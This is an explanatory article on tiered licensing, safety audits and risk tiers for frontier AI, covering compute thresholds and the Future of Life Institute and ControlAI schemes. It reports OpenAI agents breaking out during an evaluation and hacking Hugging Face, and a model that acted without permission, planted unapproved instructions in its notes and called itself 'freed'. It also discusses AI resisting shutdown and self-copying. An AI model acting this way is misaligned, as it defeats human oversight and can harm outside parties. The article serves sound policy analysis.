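# Tiered licensing and safety audits for frontier AI systems

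## What a licence, a tier and a safety audit are

Under proposals for tiered licensing of frontier AI, a company would need permission, called a licence, from a public authority before training, using or releasing a very powerful AI model. The licensing is tiered because the conditions are stricter for more dangerous models. In several proposals, the authority decides only after a safety audit, in which an outside examiner inspects the developer's work. Air travel, power generation, drug manufacture and banking have long required similar permission, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out in considering licensing for AI.

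A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, which is roughly the definition in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 paper adds danger to the definition: a frontier model is a highly capable general model that *could* have capabilities that severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because a duty to look for such capabilities has to apply before anyone knows whether the model has them. A narrow program that designs toxic molecules falls outside both definitions, however dangerous it is, and the 2023 paper favours more targeted laws for it. The paper also concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a statute, so legislators need a firmer test, usually a numerical one.

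### Permission and its weaker relatives

A licence is permission from an authority to do something that is unlawful without it. An applicant must wait until the authority grants the licence before starting the activity. The authority can attach conditions to the licence and can later withdraw it. For example, a bank in the European Union needs a licence to operate, and its supervisor can revoke it.

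Registration reverses that default. In April 2023, Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, suggested to a Senate committee (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*) that companies report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A company could carry on once it had filed its report. The government would learn who was building what but would gain no power to stop it.

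A duty to publish requires a developer to make information public. A draft bill of June 2026 would make the largest developers publish a plan for managing severe risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Critics could then point out flaws in the plan, but publication would not mean that anyone had approved it.

Penalties come later still. Some punish a breach of the rules even if nobody is hurt. The same draft, for example, has fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Liability makes a company compensate the people it has harmed. Neither requires the company to get permission before it acts.

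Emergency powers sit somewhere in between. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill from the AI developer Anthropic under which the Commerce Department could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The government would have to make the case against the model, whereas under a licence the developer has to make the case for it.

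### Before training, before internal use, before release

An approval point is a moment at which work may not continue without permission. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, imagines Microsoft holding a licence for a data centre and OpenAI applying for two more, one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. He also considers a single licence at the release stage, with conditions on how the model was trained. That would be simpler to run, but the regulator would learn that a data centre was badly secured only after the model had been stolen.

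Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a deployment licence, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a development licence, which covers earlier work. They wanted development licences to complement deployment licences for three reasons. Thieves can steal a model before release. It is also unclear when deployment begins, because developers try their models on crowdworkers and use them inside the company. And some models may never go on sale, because the developer plans to sell what the model produces. Such early controls are less common than approval for sale, but they exist in other fields. An experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

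Internal use should have its own approval point, as a recent incident illustrates. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation at the time. A licence only for release to customers does not cover such a test.

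### How a model gets its tier

A tier is a class of models or developers with its own duties. Lawmakers can sort them by training compute, measured capability, company size or estimated risk.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. Nobody tallies them one at a time. The usual estimate for a language model is

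training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments that the model processes in training. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. An invented model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector can check this from the hardware. If the developer ran 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and got 40 per cent of that in practice, the cluster would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the same total in about 104 days.

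A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The invented model falls just under it but would exceed it if trained on 34 trillion tokens. Matheny's 10²⁷ isn't directly comparable because he counted bit operations. If each number has 16 bits, the simplest conversion gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A statute also has to specify whether later rounds of training count towards the total.

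A developer can estimate compute before the model exists, so a compute threshold can trigger a duty before training starts. But better data and algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, as Anderljung and colleagues themselves noted, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Under the 2025 bill the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

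Measured capability is closer to what people fear. A regulator might test whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers, and put it in a stricter tier if it can. But the test can't be run until the model exists, and the result is only as good as the test. Company size, such as annual revenue above $500 million, is easy to verify but is a poor guide to what any particular model can do. Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines criteria. Baker Botts reports that it would cover a developer only if it trains very large models and exceeds either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

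Estimated risk depends on the model, the safeguards around it, who can use it, and what those people could have done without it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Anderljung and colleagues sketched a scale based on estimated risk. A model very unlikely to pose severe risks would face no extra restrictions on its deployment. A model with inconclusive results would be monitored closely for a period, perhaps 12 months, with limits on who could receive a copy. If assessors found severe risks in some uses but not in others, the developer would have to check customers' identities, prohibit certain applications and show that its safeguards worked. At the highest level of risk, the developer would not deploy the model. Estimated risk is the most sensible basis for a tier, but also the easiest to dispute, because someone has to estimate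 it.

### Evaluation, safety case, audit

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an example in written evidence to the Senate (Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could carry out certain autonomous actions.

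A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer that wants to sell access to a model with a good knowledge of virology might argue that the model fails tests on the hardest laboratory steps, and that a filter blocks its answers where it passes. The developer might add that hired attackers spent weeks on the filter and seldom got through, and that staff watch for customers who do. Evaluations supply some of this evidence, and the rest concerns filters, people and procedures. If the developer later publishes the model for anyone to download, most of the argument no longer holds, even though the test scores stay the same.

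A safety audit is an outside examination of a developer's systems, practices and claims against a stated standard. An auditor of the virology model might rerun some of the tests, ask who chose them, read the monitoring logs, and check that the model on sale is the one that was tested. Anderljung and colleagues thought that outside examiners needed skill with current models, access close to what a user would have, enough money and time, and a way to report their findings to the public or a regulator. They also wanted examiners to be able to review each proposed update quickly. They worried that a shallow audit would produce false assurance, which may be worse than no audit if an authority relies on it. A bad audit result also can't block a model by itself, so somebody must have the power to refuse it.

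### The proposals of 2023

The idea took shape in American politics in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*). When a senator asked what they would do, Altman replied that he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (quoted in Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. His written testimony was softer and suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for development and release, although licensing and registration give a government very different powers.

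Matheny moved towards requiring permission over the same year. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as calling for "a licensing regime". By August he was arguing that a federal regulator could license large concentrations of AI chips, because so few organisations buy them (GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023)).

The most careful version of the proposal is the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. They thought that licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. In September of that year, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an independent oversight body. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would have companies "register" with this body, but the heading refers to a licensing regime and the text goes on to list conditions for the licence.

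Congress did not enact the framework, and GPT-4, the example it used, is several generations old, but the arguments of 2023 are still more relevant than the texts. The leading House bill of 2026 would license the organisations that assess developers, not the developers themselves. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing.

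### Should a developer have to ask first?

The case for requiring permission in advance rests on harms that a later penalty cannot undo. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Anderljung and colleagues note that within a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the model, on multiple websites, and a fine cannot remove those copies. LLaMA was not dangerous in the relevant sense, but a more capable model would leak in the same way.

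Schuett and colleagues also observe that the costs to outsiders might exceed what a developer could ever pay. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage can lose at most $100 billion, so the threat of liability covers only a tenth of the damage. They add that even without this limit, competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety. A developer may also not know what its system can do, since dangerous capabilities can appear without warning.

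None of this supports a licence for ordinary software. If a chatbot misquotes a refund policy, compensation afterwards works perfectly well.

Requiring permission in advance adds cost and delay. A regulator who is unsure can always ask for one more test, and Anderljung and colleagues feared that the burden would fall on safety research too. Smith noted that companies and universities had expertise in machine learning that the federal government lacked, and he thought speed might be a licensing body's most important quality. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* judged Altman's proposal not ready in 2023. That was a judgement about timing, and attitudes have since changed. WLRN reports that in September 2026 Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories agreed with a call from Anthropic's chief executive for a slower pace. Their agreement is some evidence that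 the danger has grown, but not that regulators have become quicker or better informed.

One objection to licensing is that it favours incumbents, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than newcomers and may even welcome it. A high threshold partly addresses this. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected frontier models to cost upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so the rules would apply to only a handful of rich companies. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai site, argued that whoever holds the full version of a powerful model has far more power than people who use it through a restricted service, and that licensing keeps the first group small. No threshold resolves that objection. The essay also pointed to the white paper's ties with OpenAI and Google. Anderljung,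 Schuett and Trager called suspicion about such ties healthy.

Freely available models also complicate licensing. AI algorithms are not scarce in the way that radio frequencies are, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, and a scale threshold leaves many lesser models outside the licensing system. The exclusion is deliberate and does little harm while those models stay well behind the licensed ones, but it becomes a serious problem if free models reach the capabilities that justified licensing.

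BigDATAwire (2023) quotes Tim Sweeney comparing a licence to write code with a licence to speak. This objection is stronger against controls on publishing a model than against controls on a data centre. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had nearly the opposite worry. In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she predicted a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let licensed companies escape real liability. Lawmakers can require licences and still hold companies liable, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed.

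### Five questions for any regime

Schemes called "licensing" can have little else in common. They can differ in what triggers the duty to hold a licence, who checks compliance, what evidence the developer must produce, who can refuse a licence, and what appeal is available.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework answers some of these questions well. It requires a licence for sophisticated general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, though it gives no numerical threshold for "sophisticated". The oversight body does the checking and may audit applicants. As evidence, applicants need working programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Presumably the same body can refuse a licence, since it administers them. The senators wrote nothing about appeals. If a developer can't appeal, one mistaken official can hold up a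 harmless model indefinitely. If it can keep selling the model during an appeal, the refusal has little effect until the appeal is over.

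## The Future of Life Institute's five risk tiers

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) specifies how to assign AI systems to risk tiers, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley left "sophisticated" undefined. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, would score each system on autonomy, generality and intelligence. The number of strong scores sets the tier, from Risk Tier 0 (RT0) for none to RT3 for all three. RT4 covers any system, regardless of its scores, that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train or uses more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second in inference (running the finished model).

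Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars have strong autonomy, but GPT-4 does not. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it to do, and can learn much more. GPT-4 has strong generality. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks. The institute calls a system with all three properties AGI, which usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", a machine that matches people at most intellectual work.

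| Tier | Trigger | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | No strong score | None | None |
| RT1 | One strong score | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including black-box and white-box red-teaming |
| RT2 | Two strong scores | Registration with the developer's national authority | National authorities approve the developer's assessment, which must bound the risk of major harm below an authorised level |
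| RT3 | Three strong scores | The developer's national authority approves a safety and security plan | National authorities certify a formal verification of cybersecurity, controllability, a non-removable kill switch and robustness to malicious use |
| RT4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in inference | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

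Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. A black-box tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tester can also look inside the model. The duties before deployment apply in every country where people can use the system, so Brazil could refuse a model that the United States had approved. The institute defends these rules by comparing AI with other industries, including those that make nuclear reactors and sandwiches. It sets no authorised level of risk for RT2, provides for no appeal, and does not specify what follows from a bad audit at RT1.

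A company's internal use of a system falls between the two approval points. The Future of Life Institute's newer proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published in December 2026, may close that gap. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

### Scoring a model

The institute classified three systems as examples. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is better than any human at that task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it belongs in RT1. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could answer questions and help with simple code, but it was inaccurate and reasoned poorly. Generality is its only strong score, so it is also in RT1. OpenAI's o3, new when the institute wrote, was just as general and could answer PhD-level science questions, so it has two strong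 scores and belongs in RT2.

Those results look reasonable, but the same definitions give strange results for game-playing programs. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in RT2 with o3, so DeepMind would need an approved numerical bound on the major harm MuZero might do. A game of chess is arguably a many-step task without human oversight, so a literal reader could put MuZero in RT3. An ordinary chess app would need a national safety audit, because it outplays human experts and the lower tiers have no minimum size. A sensible regulator would leave the app alone, but would have to apply a test other than the written one to do so.

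The tiers can also rate a system too low. A narrow program with expert knowledge of viruses goes in RT1 with AlphaFold because it has only one strong score. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, thinks such a system should probably go in a higher tier even if it can't act on its own, as he writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay published a month after the institute's proposal. He is right, so regulators need to consider what a system is good at as well as how many strong scores it has.

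The institute doesn't say who assigns the scores. A developer has a commercial reason to score its own system low, and no authority would review a system scored RT0. If an authority did all the scoring, it would have to examine every AI product to find the few that need oversight. The obvious compromise is to let developers score their own systems and give the authority power to overrule them, but that needs deadlines and a right of appeal.

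RT3 also poses a timing problem, because it requires approval of a plan before training, when there is no system to score. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests assigning a preliminary tier based on a forecast of the model's ability, checking the forecast at points during training, and classifying the model again afterwards. Developers can predict a model's general ability fairly well from its compute, data and design. Forecasts are less reliable for models specialised in fields such as biology, and for models that get better results by reasoning for longer when in use.

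### A model from late 2026

OpenAI decided in September 2026 to hold back a new model because of safety problems, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Reuters identified it as GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model is easy to score for generality and intelligence, since o3 qualified on both in early 2025 and a much newer OpenAI model is unlikely to do worse on either.

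A strong score for autonomy is harder to justify. Entrepreneur reports that the model sometimes acted without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools where that could be unsafe. This is evidence of a tendency to act alone more than of the skill to do so. But OpenAI's agents showed plenty of skill when they broke into Hugging Face that summer, and this model is unlikely to have much less. It would probably receive three strong scores, which would place it in RT3.

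It could still be in RT4. The earlier cluster of 25,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but one ten times as large would need only 116 days. OpenAI would have to supply the real figure and the records behind it.

If the model stayed under the cap, OpenAI would have needed approval of its safety and security plan before training. The institute doesn't list the plan's contents. A useful plan would presumably cover who can access the model's weights, how the training environment is cut off from the internet, which tests OpenAI runs during training, and which results would lead it to stop the run.

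Before release, OpenAI would have to submit formal proofs to the authority of each country where it wanted customers. The proofs would have to show that the system is secure against attack, stays under human control, has a kill switch that nobody can remove, and withstands malicious use. The institute's control requirement includes a proof that the system will never resist being turned off.

OpenAI's findings would make the proof required at RT3 hard to produce. During training, the model sometimes inserted unapproved instructions into notes that summarised its work, and in one instance it wrote that it was "freed" and answered to no one. OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare. That would help at RT2, where a low frequency can go into a risk estimate, but at RT3 a single confirmed breach of the specification would invalidate the proof.

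Other developers would probably do no better. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the institute's July index, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. The report credited the companies' research and monitoring but found their measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on such risks, so its index isn't a neutral source. Still, a developer that could prove its systems would stay under control would have strong reason to publish the proof.

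### Near a boundary, and after release

A small difference in a test score can change which safety requirements apply to a model. Suppose "expert level" meant matching experts on 70 per cent of a set of tasks, and the test had a margin of error of five percentage points. A model that scored 68 per cent might really be above the threshold. If it were already strong in autonomy and generality, those two points would determine whether its developer had to provide a risk estimate or a mathematical proof.

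Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer, which the institute's proposal lacks. With the invented numbers above, an authority would place any system scoring over 65 per cent in the higher tier. They want the buffer to shrink as measurement improves and to be larger in the more dangerous tiers. There would still be a boundary, but most mistakes would put a system in too high a tier rather than too low a one.

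Developers would also have a reason to stop just short of RT3, most easily by limiting autonomy. The institute would welcome this, because it wants companies to build "Tool AI", its term for systems that people can control with a level of confidence that matches the risk. Aguirre concedes that this is harder than it sounds, since greatly increasing one property tends to raise the others, and a highly capable general model may be easy to make autonomous.

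The example of o3 shows how easily a system can gain a strong score. Suppose it only answers questions and leaves any action to the user. A customer connects it to a web browser and a program that runs code, then writes a short loop that feeds each result back to the model and asks for the next step. The combined system can carry out long tasks alone, so it now has three strong scores, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The institute has no procedure for rescoring it, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or the customer would have to provide the proof.

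Aguirre's definition addresses the problem by counting a system as autonomous if it "can easily be made to" act alone. This rule is better, but almost any capable language model can be given tools, so very few would remain in RT2. The distinction between an audit and a near-prohibition would then largely disappear for the models that matter most.

Caputo and colleagues propose that regulators and companies reconsider released systems when new tools or techniques make them substantially more capable, or when the threat changes, for example because someone discovers a new way around a model's refusals. To save time, evaluators could group older models and test a representative of each group. These measures help little once anyone can download a model, so Aguirre would assess such a model as if users had already removed every safeguard they can.

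### Proof as a licence condition

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Testing can't do this even for simple programs. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need some 10²² years. A proof deals with all of them at once. It has the form

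for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds,

where f is the program, P says which inputs are allowed, and Q says what a correct output looks like. A proof checker, itself a fairly small program, then goes through the argument line by line.

The weak point is Q. Suppose an engineer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, so the proof can be correct even when the program is useless.

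In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) accept that a neural network may be inscrutable and ask for proofs about its actions instead. The network recommends an action and supplies a proof that the action respects a guardrail, a precise rule about what may happen. For instance, a system that orders DNA might have to prove that an order contains no sequence from a prohibited list. A small trusted program could check the proof and block the order if the proof failed. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the checker can be much simpler than the network.

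The method also needs a mathematical description of anything in the wider world that an action affects. Tegmark and Omohundro believe that physical, digital and social systems can be modelled precisely enough. That is plausible for a list of DNA sequences, but much less so for a conversation with a lonely teenager, because nobody can write down in advance which replies do harm.

David Dalrymple and colleagues belong to the same programme, and the institute cites their 2024 paper for ways to produce RT2's numerical guarantees. Aguirre describes such a guarantee as a probability and a reason to believe it. He also credits Dalrymple and others with a modular design, in which several components work together in a way people can follow. Some components might be opaque, but none would be close to AGI by itself. Verifiers could then concentrate on the connections between components and the wrappers,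 the ordinary software around the opaque parts.

RT3 goes further and requires proof that the whole system will never resist being turned off. Engineers could prove that a circuit cuts the power to a server, but the model might already have copied itself to another server, or might persuade the technician not to use the switch. The specification would have to describe the technician and every other computer within reach to exclude those cases. Proving the property from the network itself would be harder still, since nobody knows how to express "resist" as a statement about hundreds of billions of weights.

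*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several doubts of this kind. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that provably safe AGI was possible only for a fictitious design that needed an infeasible amount of computation. He added that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. The paper also quotes the view that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. These are experts' intuitions, not theorems, but the 2025 proposal does not refute them. Aguirre himself writes that verification works today for quite short programs and simple properties.

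So RT3 is a ban for now, despite its provisions for certification. The institute replies that future systems need not be black boxes. It expects AI to become good at writing code together with proofs, so that developers could deploy verifiable code containing what a network has learned instead of the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro place similar hopes in automated theorem proving and in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute.

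This is a serious reply for something like a navigation system. It is harder to believe for a chatbot, because there is no obvious short program that could produce its command of English. Better theorem provers would also find proofs faster, but they wouldn't help anyone decide what to prove.

The institute probably doesn't mind if RT3 stays empty for years, since it says nobody knows how to control AGI and that Tool AI can deliver almost all the benefits. But a legislature that wants a prohibition should enact one openly. An authority that administers an impossible condition will come under constant pressure to accept something weaker as a proof.

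Aguirre's version of RT3 is weaker than the institute's. It requires a safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm and meets a similar list of specifications, with "alignment with human values" added. He presents the essay as his own opinion, compatible with the institute's position, but a developer could conceivably satisfy his requirement, while the institute's amounts to a ban.

### Tiers by expected harm

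The Oxford memo starts from how much harm a system is likely to do. In its simplest form,

expected harm = the sum, over possible harms, of probability × severity.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is 10 deaths a year. A filter that stops nine out of ten such attempts reduces this to one death a year, which might move the model to a lower tier in a scheme based on expected harm. Under the institute's scheme, the model stays in the same tier because it is still as general and intelligent as before.

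Caputo and colleagues would supplement the average with a grid that sets likelihood against severity. In their example, society accepts a 1 per cent chance of serious harm but rejects a 5 per cent chance. A company could then choose the cheapest safeguards that bring its model down to an acceptable tier, and an outside audit or a safety case would confirm the result. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe the safeguards for each tier. That may be wiser while nobody knows how well the safeguards work, and they think prescribing protection against theft of the model's weights may be worthwhile whatever the cost.

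All this depends on the probabilities. If the plausible range for the hypothetical attack runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the expected harm before filtering ranges from 100 deaths a year to one death every ten years. The memo acknowledges this uncertainty. It considers cyberattacks a promising case for estimating probabilities, because there are past incidents to compare with and small attacks are likely to come before large ones, but it says even the severity of a loss of human control is hard to estimate.

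Caputo and colleagues would use detailed scenarios where risks can't be quantified. They would rely on capabilities, as the institute does, only as a last resort, when scenarios are also inadequate. Their approach also casts doubt on RT2, where the institute requires a numerical bound for every system with two strong scores, because no honest developer could supply one for some of the gravest risks.

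The Oxford memo came out of a meeting of experts and offers groundwork for a standard, without setting cut-offs. It says that companies have the expertise to estimate the risk, but that governments and the public should choose the cut-offs by deciding how much risk to accept.

### Why the top tier is a compute cap

The top of the scheme uses a raw count of operations, although Aguirre admits that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He argues that a prohibition needs a sharper line than a set of conditions does. Regulators can use judgement in a grey area, but China and the United States will not trust each other to stop at a line that each side interprets for itself.

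A bill before Congress shows this difficulty. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of the institute's cap, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Its permanent ban, however, would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough fields had become unacceptable. The institute's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP does not require that judgment.

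Compute is also scarce and easy to locate. Aguirre notes that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the relevant chips. A handful of firms could therefore verify a cap. A chip can be built to stop working unless it regularly receives a signed permission, or to connect only to other approved chips, which limits the size of a cluster. An authority can also check where a chip is by timing its signed reply, because the reply can't travel faster than light.

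The cap on inference is meant to limit how fast a system runs. Aguirre compares controlling a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, to running a company whose employees all work a hundred times faster than the chief executive. He estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the cap of 10²⁰ is equivalent to about 100,000 chips.

He also specifies which computation counts toward the total, which the institute's own text does not. The total includes all computation that could have affected the result, including preparing the data and training any other model that supplied it. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses its answers to train a smaller one with another 2 × 10²⁶. The smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁷, which is over the cap even though neither run exceeded it. Trial models that people looked at and discarded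 don't count, which leaves developers some room to understate their totals.

Aguirre wants the cap to stop a runaway in which AI systems improve themselves into superintelligence, and to give slower institutions more time. He doesn't expect it to prevent AGI. In March 2025 his proposed cap was above the compute of any existing model. He would start with a reporting duty at 10²⁵ FLOP and make developers of AGI strictly liable (liable for harm even without fault), because he thinks legislators can clarify liability faster than they can build a regulator. The cap could move down as algorithms improve, or up if developers produced provable guarantees of safety. He accepts that people will object to the surveillance of computing, and that at the national level this surveillance looks a lot like nationalising computing.

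## Licences for each stage of development: ControlAI's scheme and drug-style approval

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes separate licences for running large data centres, training models in them, and building applications with those models. Its short brief for American legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would require a licence for developers that cross a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Future of Life Institute would forbid work above its own cap, which is a hundred times higher.

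### Three licences

A cloud provider or data-centre operator would need a compute licence once its machines exceeded 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. *Keep the Future Human* estimates that 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost some $3 million at 2023 prices, so a well-equipped university might need a licence. At full capacity, a data centre of that size would take 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP at which training a model requires permission, so anything smaller is too slow to matter much on its own.

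*The AI regulator's toolbox* describes a lighter version of the same control, a government register of who owns the best chips. Nvidia would declare who buys its chips, and Amazon's cloud business would declare who rents them.

The training licence applies above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold EU law also uses. An applicant submits a detailed plan for managing the model's risks in its intended use, including procedures for shutting it down. In a version of the brief for other countries, ControlAI asks that this plan match the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

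Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, and must declare the application's purpose and sector. Approval is automatic if the application is substantially similar to a licensed one and adds no significant capability. ControlAI wants this licence partly to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for one narrow, harmless-looking use.

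### One developer's path through the scheme

Suppose a start-up called Alder wants to train a medical language model with 70 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Alder plans to rent 4,000 chips for three months.

The cloud company must already have a compute licence, which the regulator could have refused if the company kept poor records of its hardware. The cloud company checks Alder's identity and can refuse the order if it can't establish who is behind it. Presumably it would also ask to see Alder's training licence, though ControlAI doesn't say so explicitly.

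To get that licence, Alder submits its risk plan. If the regulator rejects the plan, Alder can improve it or cut the training data to 22 trillion tokens. The cut would lower training compute to 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which requires no training licence, and would probably make the model only slightly worse. If Alder gets the licence and goes ahead, the regulator monitors the work and can order a shutdown.

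Alder's first product summarises patients' notes for hospital doctors. To get an application licence, Alder has to declare the product's purpose and its sector, which is health, and the regulator can refuse the licence. The product may also need approval as a medical device. A year later, a rival builds a similar product on the same model and gets its licence automatically. When Alder adds a feature that lets the model order prescriptions, Alder has to apply again because this is a significant new capability.

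The scheme has no clear approval point for Alder's internal use of the model, because it is unclear whether a tool for the company's own engineers counts as an application. It also has no approval point for publishing the weights. In principle, everyone who downloaded the weights and built something with them would need a licence, but nobody could enforce this. ControlAI sets no deadline for decisions and describes no appeal.

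A popular model might have thousands of applications, so the regulator would have to approve nearly all of them automatically. Much would then depend on what "substantially similar" means. Declaring a purpose is also easy for Alder but nearly meaningless for a general assistant, whose purpose is whatever the user asks for. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* takes this objection further, arguing that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm, so a rule that demands such assurance ends up barring people from using models directly. Nobody can give that guarantee, but a licence need not demand it. Drug regulators have some idea how often a medicine kills patients and what patients gain from it, so they can approve one that is occasionally fatal.

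### What no licence would allow

ControlAI would also prohibit certain capabilities outright, even in models below the compute thresholds. No AI could surpass human intelligence in general tasks. No AI could escape its designated environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, and the regulator could forbid even authorised access to outside networks if it judged the scope unsafe. No AI could improve or develop other AI systems. Finally, nobody could develop or deploy an "unbounded" AI, meaning one without a safety case to show that it won't use its dangerous capabilities. (The American text accidentally says the reverse, but the international version is clear.)

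The ban on AI that improves AI is the hardest to apply as written. A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in a training script is using one AI to develop another. ControlAI is worried about the much narrower problem of runaway development outside human control, so a regulator would need a rule that separates the two. The distinction matters because, under the international version of ControlAI's scheme, a developer that breaks a prohibition could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and face criminal charges.

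In the United States, ControlAI would create the regulator from the AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to study advanced models. The regulator would be an independent agency outside the Commerce Department, run by commissioners whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. Neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from AI companies could fund the agency, as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model to be shut down.

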